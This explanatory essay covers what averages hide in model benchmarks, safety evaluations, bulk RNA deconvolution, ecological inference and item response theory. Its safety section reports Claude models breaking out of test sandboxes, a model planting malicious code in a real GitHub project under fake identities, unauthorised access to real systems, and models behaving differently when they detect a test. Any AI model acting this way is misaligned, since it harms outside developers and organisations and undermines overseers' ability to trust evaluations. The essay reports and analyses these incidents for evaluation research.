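Developers regularly retire old models, so companies that have built software on them must move to newer ones, which they often choose by comparing benchmark scores. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied how such upgrades affect individual items. They ran 900 items 50 times each on three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for a total of 135,000 runs.

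Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably worse if its pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant after a correction for the number of items tested. They counted reliable improvements in the same way. To check that these rules excluded random variation, they shuffled the results between the old and new models 1,000 times. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no item met the criteria.

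| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard (mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
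| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contained both improvements and losses, as did the direct comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that switched to GPT-5.5 for its large gain in mathematics would also have had reliable losses on 6 of the 100 mathematics items.

How much a loss matters depends on the user. IFBench has a strict grading program and a looser one that allows small differences in format. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict grading but by only 0.04 points under loose grading, so nearly all the decline came from formatting. A person reading the answers might not notice the change, but software that requires an exact format could stop working.

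These findings depended on running each item repeatedly. Xu and Wu also picked one run per item at random from each model, which is all that many evaluators would have. Across the nine comparisons there were 202 reliable losses, but only 87 of them appeared in the single runs as a pass turning into a fail. In the same runs, 88 other passes turned into fails on items that had not reliably got worse. Publishing item-level grades from one run each would therefore have produced a list of apparent losses that was about half wrong and missed more than half of the real ones.

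The percentages in the table are probably higher than they would be on an easier test. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models passed some items only some of the time. On several popular alternatives, models passed or failed most items almost every time, leaving less room for change. Even on the chosen knowledge benchmark, more than three-quarters of items showed no practically important change. The study also covers only one developer's models.

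If the items that got worse have something in common, they may reflect a failure that will recur on similar requests. *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) describes a possible example from a physics test of 26 items about graphs. Average accuracy rose from 43% with GPT-4 to 84% with GPT-5, but on one item it fell from 81.6% to 40%. The newer model appeared to misread the graphs offered as answer choices. It might misread graphs in other requests too, but a single item is weak evidence of a general problem.

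In *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, the newer version of the MiMo model improved overall but got worse in the category for CUDA, a system for programming graphics chips. An evaluator could find that loss by looking at category scores, but losses on individual items are harder to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined possible warning signs, including the models' confidence in their answers, and found none that worked universally.

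Changing a model's settings can also replace one kind of mistake with another. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) had models bid in simulated auctions and calculated the cost of their mistakes. With more computation per decision, GPT-5.4 lost far fewer auctions that it should have won, and the cost of those losses fell by a factor of 4.9. But the cost of setting prices too low rose from $3,054 to $5,058. The total cost of mistakes fell by nearly 40%, but the setting was no improvement for a seller mainly worried about underpricing.

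### What a safety rate leaves out

Evaluators also summarise dangerous behaviour with averages. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. One test placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

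Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% unless there were very few scenarios. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is probably noise. In a test of 1,000 scenarios, the standard error of a 3.1% rate would be about 0.5 points.

Like any aggregate score, the rate does not show where the failures are. If the model failed 31 of 1,000 scenarios, it might have had a 3.1% chance of failing each one, or it might always fail 31 that share some feature, such as an expired password that blocks the task. Running each scenario a second time would help distinguish the two. About one of the 31 failures would recur in the first case, and all of them would in the second. If expired passwords do cause the failures, a company whose systems often have them could see a failure rate far above 3.1%.

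The rate also does not reflect how serious the failures are, since each counts once. Suppose 38 of the older model's 39 failures per 100 scenarios were trivial and one was serious, while the newer model had one trivial failure and two serious ones per 100. The failure rate would have fallen by more than 90% while serious failures doubled. Nothing suggests that this happened with Mythos 5.2, but the two rates alone could not rule it out.

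The scenarios also deliberately overrepresent situations that encourage a model to leave the sandbox, so the 3.1% is not an estimate for ordinary use. A model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

A failure rate does not show how severe the failures were. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, evaluated Mythos 5, and the model took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 tests, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). That is a rate of 21%, although with so few tests the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. In one case the model tried to put malicious code into a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to persuade the developers, who were not part of the test, to accept it. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored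 Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic itself described the behaviour as severe.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The company searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training and found no others as serious, except the AISI case, which it planned to assess separately. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million.

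All four incidents, however, occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. An earlier search had found three of the incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible. That is one in 47,000, about 2,500 times the rate in the full collection. If the error affected only some of the 141,000 runs, the rate among those runs must have been higher still.

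The one-in-120-million figure depends mostly on how many unrelated transcripts the company included in the search, so it would be a poor guide to what happens the next time someone connects such a test to the internet by mistake. The count of four excludes any incident that software missed when it picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access for Claude to review.

### What developers publish beyond averages

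Developers now break down many of their safety results by type of harm. An overall safety score could have hidden most of the differences reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. In long conversations, the model improved on requests about biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. On single requests, it gave harmless responses slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. As an agent, it helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

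The Mythos 5.2 card covers even more separate measures. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its sections on sandbox escapes, honesty, AISI's tests and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in material it reads. The card also includes findings by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) says it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers therefore get a second opinion, but not one fully independent of Anthropic.

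More categories do not guarantee that readers can interpret the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for unclear wording and incomplete results on how often the model recognised tests, and for giving little information about how this recognition affected its behaviour. The developer also chooses the categories, and each category score is still an average. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that some harmful behaviour occurs only in particular contexts and is both harder to find and more damaging than the company expects.

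Item-level results would let outsiders form their own groups. Burnell and colleagues called for their release in 2023, and some researchers now provide them. Xu and Wu published every response in their study with its grade, so others can apply a different grading rule or look for patterns without paying for new runs, even after OpenAI retires the models. The release was fairly easy because the items were already public and contained no private conversations.

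For many other tests, release has drawbacks. Once items and answers are on the internet, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then pass by remembering the answers, a problem known as contamination. If a public list shows that a model failed 30 of 1,000 items, its developer could also train it on those 30 and raise its score, yet leave it unable to handle similar requests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* notes that combined tests inherit contamination from the originals, whose licences may also restrict reuse. Transcripts of real use can contain users' medical details, business plans or passwords, and removing names may not be enough to protect those users.

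Evaluators can avoid some of these drawbacks by publishing the grades and a general description of each item while keeping the text secret. Readers could then calculate results for the described categories but could not discover a group the descriptions left out, such as patients without chest drains. Evaluators can also give full transcripts to a few outside evaluators under an agreement. In August 2026, Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR when it noticed a set with internet access that its first search had missed. That set contained the fourth of its security incidents.

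## How is the make-up of a mixed tissue recovered from bulk data?

Reference-based deconvolution estimates the share of each cell type in a bulk sample by comparing the sample's expression profile with a typical profile for each type. Researchers now usually take these typical profiles from single-cell data.

Researchers could also count the cell types in the single-cell data directly, but the counts are often wrong because some cells are too large, sticky or fragile to survive the preparation. Huuki-Myers, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark of cellular deconvolution methods using a multi-assay dataset*, checked such counts in human brain tissue. They sequenced single nuclei, a variant that reads RNA from the nucleus instead of the whole cell, and counted cells under a microscope in slices from the same tissue blocks. Across 11 or 12 samples, the cell-type shares from the two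 methods correlated at 0.81 for inhibitory neurons but at −0.41 for the cells that line blood vessels. Single-cell data can therefore provide good expression profiles even when the shares counted from it are wrong.

### The signature matrix and the fit

Tsoucas, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate estimation of cell-type composition from gene expression data*, describe how to build the reference:

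1. Software groups single cells with similar expression, and researchers label each group as a cell type.
2. A statistical test picks out marker genes, whose expression differs between one type and the others.
3. For each type, the software averages each marker's expression over all the cells of that type.

The result is a signature matrix, S, with a row for each marker gene and a column for each cell type. One widely used example, LM22, covers 547 marker genes and 22 types of human immune cell, according to *Digital cytometry of leukocyte landscapes reveals shared correlates of rejection*, a study of organ transplants. LM22's profiles come from microarrays, not RNA sequencing.

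If b is the bulk profile and p is the list of unknown shares, the model is

b = Sp.

This is the mixture equation from earlier, written for all the marker genes at once. There are usually far more genes than cell types, so no set of shares fits every gene exactly. Least squares chooses the shares that minimise

the sum over genes of (b(i) − (Sp)(i))²,

where b(i) is the measured value for gene i and (Sp)(i) is the value that the shares predict. No share may be negative, and the shares must add up to 1. The model treats every cell as a member of one listed type, although real cells can also be in between.

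The columns of S must also differ enough. If two cell types have nearly the same profile, then 5% of one and 15% of the other predict almost the same bulk values as 15% and 5%, and small errors in the data determine which answer the software gives.

### A worked example with two genes

Suppose a tissue contains two cell types. Common cells average 100 RNA copies of gene A and 10 of gene B. Rare cells average 5 copies of gene A and 200 of gene B. If 10% of the cells are rare, the bulk averages are

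gene A: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5

gene B: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29.

If rare cells make up a share p of the tissue, the bulk reading should be 100 − 95p for gene A and 10 + 190p for gene B. Solving either equation with its bulk reading gives p = 0.1. A 5% error in the gene B reading would shift that gene's estimate of p by less than one percentage point.

When rare cells have a share of 0.1%, the reading is 99.905 for gene A and 10.19 for gene B. Without rare cells, the readings would be 100 and 10. The rare cells raise the gene B reading by only 1.9%, so if that reading can be off by 5% in either direction, the share estimated from it could be anything from zero to 0.37%.

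More sequencing reduces the random part of that error, but it cannot correct the reference. If this donor's common cells have 10.5 copies of gene B instead of the 10 in the reference, the bulk value is 10.69 and the estimate is 0.36%, more than three times the true share.

Rare cells are much easier to detect when they express a marker gene that common cells do not. Suppose rare cells have 200 copies of gene C and common cells have none. If rare cells make up 0.1% of the sample, the average for gene C is 0.2 instead of 0. If each unit of average expression yields 100 reads, the rare cells add about 20 reads to gene C and 19 to gene B. The 20 reads are easy to detect because common cells contribute none to gene C, whereas the 19 are added to 1,000 reads from common cells, a count that varies by about 32 from chance alone.

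Few real markers are expressed in only one cell type. If common cells have 0.2 copies of gene C and the reference lists zero, the estimated share doubles. Huuki-Myers and colleagues therefore propose Mean Ratio, a method for finding marker genes with high expression in the target type and minimal expression in the others.

### What newer methods change

Ordinary least squares is inherently weak at estimating rare types because it adds up squared errors in absolute units, so the most strongly expressed genes count most. In the earlier example with genes A and B, if the true rare share is 0.1% and gene A is measured 1% too low while gene B is exactly right, the best fit to both genes puts the rare share at 0.31%. Tsoucas and colleagues showed the same problem in a simulation of three cell types that varied the share of one type from 33.3% down to 0.02%. At the low end, the estimate was wrong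 by a large multiple of the true share.

Their method, DWLS (dampened weighted least squares), divides each gene's squared error by the square of its predicted value. An error of 1% then counts equally for a strongly and a weakly expressed gene. In the two-gene example, the estimate drops from 0.31% to about 0.103%. Because the weights depend on the predicted values, the software starts with an ordinary fit, calculates weights from it, and fits again, repeating until the estimate stabilizes. A cap on the weights prevents one or two barely expressed genes from dominating the fit.

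Tsoucas and colleagues tested DWLS on 27 artificial bulk samples, which they made by averaging single-cell data. The rarest types were dendritic cells, a kind of immune cell, and endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, each averaging about 1% of the cells or slightly less. The estimated and true shares correlated at 0.93 for dendritic cells and 0.81 for endothelial cells, compared with 0.66 and 0.44 for a constrained fit without the weights. The errors were still large. Across all cell types, the estimated and true shares differed on average by 53% of their mean, compared with 63% without the weights.

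MuSiC, described in *Bulk tissue cell type deconvolution with multi-subject single-cell expression reference* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2019), accounts for variation between people. It uses single-cell data from several donors and gives more weight to genes whose expression within a cell type varies little between donors. This would reduce the influence of a gene like B in the donor with 10.5 copies. For similar cell types, MuSiC first estimates the share of the whole family, then divides it among the members using a new selection of genes chosen for that step.

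The staged approach made a clear difference in mouse kidneys. Cells of the distal convoluted tubule should make up about 10–20% of a kidney, but they resemble the more numerous cells of the proximal tubule. CIBERSORT, an older method, found none of these distal cells in any of three sets of bulk samples, while MuSiC estimated 8–20%.

CIBERSORTx, the successor to CIBERSORT, uses support vector regression instead of least squares. The fit ignores errors below a threshold and counts larger ones in proportion to their size rather than their square, so a few genes with large errors have less influence. CIBERSORTx can also correct for differences in laboratory technique by adjusting either the bulk data or the signature matrix. When Huuki-Myers and colleagues prepared RNA from the same brain tissue in two standard ways, about 9% of genes gave significantly different readings.

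In *Cell type and gene expression deconvolution with BayesPrism enables Bayesian integrative analysis*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2022) use single-cell profiles as a starting estimate (a prior) rather than a fixed reference. For each bulk sample, their software, BayesPrism, then infers both the share of each cell type and its expression of every gene. This suits tumours because cancer cells differ so much between patients that another patient's cells are a poor reference. In simulated brain tumours that were more than half cancer cells, the correlation between the inferred and true expression of those cells was above 0.95.

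Scaden uses neural networks instead of a signature matrix, three of them according to the review *Deep learning based deconvolution methods* (2025), and trains them on artificial bulk samples. Software makes each sample by drawing cells from single-cell data and adding up their expression, so the correct cell-type shares are known. *Cross-platform transcriptional profiling identifies common and distinct molecular pathologies*, a study of dementia and related brain diseases, used 24,000 artificial samples of 1,000 cells each, so a single cell made up 0.1% of a sample.

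### How small a share can these methods detect?

The developers of DWLS, MuSiC and BayesPrism each reported that their method beat its rivals, so independent comparisons are more informative. The largest was a public competition, the Tumor Deconvolution DREAM Challenge. *Community assessment of methods to deconvolve cellular composition from bulk gene expression* (White, de Reyniès and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 methods from the contestants and six published ones. The organisers extracted RNA from purified immune cells, other tissue cells and cancer cells, and combined it in known proportions to make 96 laboratory mixtures. They made 140 more by computer.

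For each cell type, White and colleagues correlated the estimated shares with the true ones across samples. The median score was 0.75 for eight broad populations, such as B cells and fibroblasts, and 0.61 for 14 finer ones. CIBERSORTx scored highest on the broad populations (0.90), and a neural network called Aginome-XMU scored highest on the finer ones (0.76). Combining the rankings from all the methods worked only slightly better than the best single method, which suggests that the methods extract much the same information from the data.

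Correlation is a lenient measure for this purpose. A method that always reported double the true share would get a perfect score.

White and colleagues also measured the limit of detection, the smallest share at which a method can detect a cell type. They added each type to computer-made mixtures of the others, at shares from 0% to 40%, and looked for the share above which the estimates always differed significantly from those at 0%. They also measured spillover, which is signal from one cell type wrongly attributed to a similar one, by running the methods on pure samples of one type and recording how much of the other types each method estimated.

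| Cell type | Median spillover into this type | Limit of detection, best method |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrophils | about 5% | about 0.2% |
| Monocytes | 8% | about 1% |
| CD4+ T cells, all kinds | 16% | 6% |
| Macrophages | 12% | 8% |
| Memory CD4+ T cells | 21% | 22% |

A cell type's similarity to other types affected detection at least as much as its rarity did. Neutrophils have a distinctive profile, so the best methods could detect them at a share of 1 cell in 500. Memory CD4+ T cells, which respond to infections the body has met before, closely resemble other CD4+ T cells, and no method could reliably detect them below about 1 cell in 5.

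Even these limits are optimistic, because each comes from the best method for that cell type, and a user has to choose a method without knowing which is best for the tissue at hand. Seven methods had average limits of 3–4% across the broad populations. Each limit also comes from comparing ten mixtures that contained the cell type with ten that did not, and a single patient's sample gives much weaker evidence.

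Methods that estimate a tissue's make-up from bulk data would probably have missed the melanoma cells that were primed to resist vemurafenib, because those cells were rare and expressed relatively few genes differently from their neighbours.

### Unequal amounts of RNA

The DREAM organisers mixed RNA, not whole cells, so their test could not show what happens when one cell type contains more RNA than another. In *Transcriptome size matters for single-cell RNA-seq normalization and bulk deconvolution*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that one type of neuron in the mouse brain had about five times as much RNA as astrocytes, a type of support cell.

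If 10% of the cells in a tissue are astrocytes and the rest are these neurons, the astrocytes supply 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units of RNA and the neurons supply 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so only 2.2% of the RNA comes from astrocytes. An analyst who reads shares of RNA as shares of cells will underestimate the astrocytes by more than a factor of four.

A routine step in single-cell analysis creates this error. To make cells comparable, most software scales every cell to the same total, usually 10,000 counts, which erases differences in RNA content from the reference. Lu and colleagues warn that this leads to underestimates for rare cell types with little RNA, and they offer a scaling that preserves the differences. Analysts who have a reliable figure for each type's RNA content can correct the error simply by dividing each type's share of RNA by its RNA per cell, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

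Dietrich, Merotto and colleagues (2026), in *omnideconv*, tested eight methods, including the five described above, on more than 5,500 real and simulated samples. They simulated blood and brain samples with and without realistic differences in RNA content between cell types. CIBERSORTx and BayesPrism did worse when the differences were present. This is unsurprising for BayesPrism, which estimates each type's share of the reads and assumes that this is proportional to its share of the cells. DWLS, MuSiC and Scaden did better with the differences than without them. MuSiC includes the RNA content of each cell type in its equations. The good result for DWLS is harder to explain, because Tsoucas and colleagues state that it assumes roughly equal amounts of RNA across cell types.

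### Results on real samples

Dietrich and colleagues simulated human blood samples from the same single-cell data that served as the reference, and all eight methods' estimates correlated well with the true cell proportions. The methods did less well on real blood. In one set of nine samples that distinguished several kinds of T cell, the correlation over all cell types was 0.42 for DWLS and 0.08 for AutoGeneS. Scaden was the most consistent, with correlations of 0.79 or above in three sets of real samples. MuSiC and BayesPrism had some of the largest errors because they repeatedly overestimated some cell types and underestimated others.

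Spillover was a problem here too. In real samples of pure CD8+ T cells, which kill infected cells, CIBERSORTx attributed 46% of the signal to other cell types, including 18% to natural killer cells. Scaden had the lowest spillover in the real samples, and DWLS had the lowest in simulated pure samples, where it assigned 7% of the total to the wrong types.

These results do not settle which method is best. Dietrich and colleagues ran CIBERSORTx without its correction for laboratory technique, which had worked poorly when they tried it, and they used default or recommended settings throughout. They decline to rank the methods and advise running several, because disagreement between them can reveal an error that a user could not otherwise notice.

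The hardest test used real lung tumours in which CD4+ and CD8+ T cells averaged about 0.03% and 0.01% of the sample. No method estimated both robustly. Most methods did worst with a reference made from blood, because T cells in a tumour differ from those in blood.

### When the reference lacks a cell type

Pulmonary ionocytes were discovered in 2018. Before then, no signature matrix could have had a column for them, and any deconvolution of airway tissue would have attributed their *CFTR* expression to other cells. Known cell types can also be missing from the matrix. Fat cells rarely survive preparation for single-cell sequencing, and reference data seldom include a cancer patient's own tumour cells.

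All eight methods in the omnideconv comparison force the cell-type shares to add up to 100%, so the share of any type missing from the reference is assigned to the types in it. The resulting error is spread unevenly. When Dietrich and colleagues removed monocytes from the reference, the estimates for dendritic cells, which have a similar profile, got worse in most methods.

They also simulated lung tumours with a reference that lacked the cancer cells. Even when cancer cells made up as much as 80% of the sample, the shares that CIBERSORTx, DWLS and Scaden estimated for individual healthy cell types still correlated closely with the true ones. But the estimates were far too high, because the software divides 100% among the cell types in the reference. If 80% of a sample is cancer, the estimated shares of the healthy types come out about five times too large on average. A researcher could still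 use such results to rank patients by their share of one cell type, but not to say how much of the tumour it makes up.

Developers of individual methods have been more optimistic about missing cell types. Wang and colleagues report that MuSiC stays accurate unless the missing type is the dominant one, and Chu and colleagues found BayesPrism robust to missing types. In *Missing cell types in single-cell references impact deconvolution of bulk data*, Ivich, Davidson and colleagues (2025) removed up to four types at a time from a reference for blood cells. Least squares with non-negative shares, BayesPrism and CIBERSORTx all became less accurate as more types went missing.

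### Looking for the missing type in the residual

The missing cells may still leave a trace. After the fit, an analyst can multiply the estimated shares by the signature matrix to recreate the bulk profile, then subtract the result from the real one. The difference is the residual:

residual = b − Sp̂,

where p̂ is the list of estimated shares. If the reference were complete and perfectly accurate, only measurement noise would be left.

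Suppose the tissue in the worked example also contains a third cell type that is absent from the reference. Each cell of this type has 80 copies of gene A, 40 of gene B and 100 of gene D, which the common and rare cells do not express. If the true shares are 80% common, 10% rare and 10% third type, the bulk values for genes A, B and D are 88.5, 32 and 10. A mixture of the two known types can match genes A and B exactly, and after rescaling it gives estimates of about 88% common and 12% rare cells. The predicted value for gene D is zero, so the residuals for the three genes are 0, 0 and 10.

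Only gene D shows that something is missing. The fit has attributed the third type's expression of genes A and B to the other two types, which distorts their shares. If the third type had no gene of its own, the residual would be zero and the fit would look perfect.

Ivich and colleagues calculated residuals for many artificial bulk samples and analysed them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the whole table of residuals using a few gene patterns and a strength for each pattern in each sample. When the missing cell types had distinct profiles, each matched one pattern, whose strength rose and fell with that type's true share. The match was much less clear when the missing types resembled other cells.

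The approach needs many samples in which the missing cell type's share varies. If the share were the same in every sample, the cell type's effect on the bulk data would look like a constant difference between bulk and single-cell measurements.

A more realistic test used fat tissue. Single-cell sequencing of this tissue loses fat cells and mesothelial cells, which line body cavities, while single-nucleus sequencing keeps both. Ivich and colleagues could therefore build samples that contained both types and analyse them with a reference that actually lacked them. The patterns in the residuals matched the missing types less closely than in simulations with random shares, and added noise weakened the match further, even though the two types made up more than half of the cells.

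Their technique also requires the analyst to guess how many types are missing and to work out what each pattern represents. DeconX, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Discovering reference-missing cell types in bulk transcriptomics*, automates both steps:

1. A neural network estimates the shares from the current reference, and the software calculates the residual for every sample.
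2. The software selects the 10% of samples in which the main pattern among the residuals is strongest.
3. It converts those residuals into artificial cells of a new type and removes the part of the new type's profile that known types can explain.
4. It adds the new type to the reference, retrains the network and repeats the process until a stopping rule indicates that nothing more is missing.

Fan and colleagues tested DeconX on simulated blood samples after leaving plasmablasts, which are immune cells that produce antibodies, out of the reference. DeconX recovered the plasmablast profile with a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding this profile to the reference improved the estimates for all four known cell types.

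One test used real ovarian tumours and a reference that lacked fat cells. The recovered profile was much less exact, with a similarity of 0.41, although its genes clearly indicated fat metabolism. The estimated shares of fat cells had a rank correlation of 0.94 with estimates from a complete reference. This agreement is encouraging, but neither set is a direct count of the cells.

DeconX did worst on cells that were rare or resembled a known type, and resemblance was the bigger problem. Regulatory T cells, which restrain immune responses, are so similar to other CD4+ T cells that the estimates did not follow their true shares at all. When plasmablasts and dendritic cells were both missing from the reference, the much more common plasmablasts kept DeconX from recovering the dendritic cells.

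## Can a benchmark score be taken apart in the same way?

Deconvolution works because a bulk profile contains thousands of averages. A single benchmark score is only one number, which isn't enough to work out how a model did on each part of the test.

Suppose a model passes 92% of a benchmark's items, and 1% of the items form a rare group, such as questions about children's doses. Let r be the model's pass rate on the rare items and m its pass rate on the rest. The score gives one equation:

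0.99m + 0.01r = 0.92.

The pass rate on common items, m, is 92.9% if the model fails every rare item and 91.9% if it passes them all. The score therefore determines m to within one percentage point but gives no information about the pass rate on rare items, r, which could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The unknowns also differ from those in deconvolution, where the analyst knows each cell type's typical profile and estimates the shares. With a benchmark score, a reader may know the share from a description of the test, but not the two pass rates. If the reader doesn't know the share either, there are three unknowns and one equation.

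### The same problem in census and voting data

Social scientists call this problem ecological inference, which means learning about individuals from group totals. For example, because ballots are secret, researchers may know a precinct's vote totals and racial make-up but not how each racial group voted.

In 1953 Duncan and Davis worked out how much such totals can establish without any assumptions, an approach now known as the method of bounds. *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference* (Tam Cho and Manski, 2008) reproduces Duncan and Davis's example from Chicago in 1940. Of 409,853 employed women, the census counted 27,601 as nonwhite, and 33,674 worked in domestic service. From these totals alone, the share of nonwhite women in domestic service could be anything from 0 to 100%. Even if all the nonwhite women were domestic workers, at least 6,073 domestic workers had to be white. The rate among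 white women was therefore between 1.6% and 8.8%.

For a group that makes up a share x of the items in a test with overall pass rate y, the bounds are

lowest possible pass rate = the larger of 0 and (y − (1 − x)) / x

highest possible pass rate = the smaller of 1 and y / x.

The lower bound rises above zero only when the model fails fewer items than the group contains. If the total in the example were 99.5% instead of 92%, the model would have failed 0.5% of all items, so it must have passed at least half of the rare 1%. It could still have failed every item in a group that made up 0.1% of the test.

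### What a second test adds

More totals alone do not solve the problem. Tam Cho and Manski point out that each extra precinct adds one equation and two unknowns, because each group may vote differently there than elsewhere. Goodman showed in 1953 that regression can estimate the rates if each group behaves the same way everywhere, which he called the constancy assumption. For a benchmark, the assumption is that the model's pass rate on rare items is the same in every test, and so is its pass rate on common items.

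Under that assumption, two tests with different shares of rare items are enough. If the shares are 1% and 5%, the scores are

first score = 0.99m + 0.01r

second score = 0.95m + 0.05r.

Subtracting one from the other gives

r − m = (second score − first score) / 0.04.

Dividing by 0.04 multiplies the noise by 25. If each test has 1,000 items and the model passes about 90% of them, each score has a standard error of 0.95 points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.34 points. The estimated gap between the groups then has a standard error of about 34 points. Even a true gap of 50 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, and the estimated pass rate for the rare group could easily exceed 100%. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 45,000 items per test.

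A failure of the constancy assumption causes a larger error, and adding items does not reduce it. If the common items in the second test are harder and the model's pass rate on them is 2 points lower, the second score drops by 1.9 points and the estimated gap shifts by 47.5 points.

Some newer methods replace constancy with a weaker assumption and give a range rather than a single estimate. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) estimated Covid-19 vaccination rates by political party from totals for US counties. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues expected Republicans to have lower rates than Democrats in the same county, and people of both parties to have lower rates in more Republican counties. They assumed only that these two differences ran in the same direction. About a million individual health records supported that assumption. The method gave ranges of 61–81% for Democrats and 33–56% for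 Republicans. Its range for the difference between the parties was about 67% narrower than the range from the method of bounds.

An evaluator might similarly reason that tests with more rare items also tend to have harder items of every kind. If so, and if the model does worse on rare items, the two-test estimate would overstate the gap and, apart from sampling noise, could serve as an upper limit on it.

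### Several averages from the same runs

Deconvolution becomes possible if a reader has averages of several properties of the same runs. Suppose a developer publishes an agent's pass rate, 92%, and the mean length of its runs, 23.55 steps. From earlier transcripts, a reader knows that successful runs average 20 steps, that runs in which the agent gives up average 5, and that runs in which it repeats itself until it reaches the limit take 100. If q is the share of runs that end in giving up and l is the share that end in repetition, then

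q + l = 0.08

0.92 × 20 + 5q + 100l = 23.55.

The solution is q = 3% and l = 5%. This is the equation b = Sp with run outcomes in place of cell types, and it also depends on an accurate reference. If successful runs on this test average 21 steps, the true share of repetitive runs is about 4%, not 5%. An error of that size would hide a failure mode that made up 0.1% of runs. If the reference omitted a kind of failure, the calculation would also divide those runs between the two kinds it includes.

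### Regrouping the items directly

An evaluator who kept the item-level results doesn't need these calculations. If those results mark the rare items, the evaluator can average the grades on those items.

The two tests above contain 10 and 50 rare items. If we average those 60 grades separately from the other 1,940, we can estimate the gap with a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 34 points from the totals. Both calculations use the same models and items, and the first requires only one addition, a label on each item marking whether it is rare.

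Deconvolution is therefore useful mainly to outsiders who see only totals, such as a customer comparing published scores. Even they would usually learn more by persuading the developer to release the individual grades. Regrouping those grades requires someone to have defined the group already, so finding undefined groups takes other methods, such as clustering the failures.

### Estimating ability from a response matrix

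If several models have attempted the same items, an analyst can also look for patterns in the table of their responses. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, uses such a table to estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a common version with two parameters per item:

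probability of a pass = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d))).

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. If d = 0 and a = 1.5, a model with ability 1 passes 82% of the time and one with ability −1 passes 18% of the time. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts must set both by convention.

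Fluid Benchmarking uses these estimates to choose different items for different models:

1. The researchers fit the equation to the results of 102 language models on six public benchmarks, separately for each benchmark. This gives every item a difficulty and a discrimination.
2. A new model attempts one item, and the software estimates its ability from the result.
3. The software picks the unused item with the most information about a model of that ability. With P as the predicted chance of a pass, the information is a² × P × (1 − P), which for a given discrimination is highest when P is 50%.
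4. The software updates the estimate and repeats the process until it reaches a set number of items or a set precision.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on snapshots saved during the training of six other models. They used each snapshot's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same capability. The predicted rank was off by an average of 20.0 places with ten random items scored by ordinary accuracy, and by 10.1 places with ten adaptively chosen items. Fifty adaptive items predicted rank slightly better than accuracy on the full benchmark did (off by 8.8 places against 9.1), and their results had much less random fluctuation from one snapshot to the next.

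The method is efficient because it skips items with predictable results, but this makes it poorly suited to finding surprising failures. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty 4 units below a model's ability. The predicted chance of a pass is 98.2%, and the item's information is 0.018, compared with 0.25 for an item at the model's own level. The software would rarely choose the easier item, so if a strong model failed on some easy kind of request, the test would probably never include a request of that kind.

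The software also avoids items with low discrimination. Many of these have wrong answer keys, and avoiding them cut the number of mislabelled items from 0.75 to 0.01 per 100 items chosen. But an item can also have low discrimination because strong and weak models share a real flaw and fail it equally often, and the grades alone are not enough to tell that flaw from a wrong answer key.

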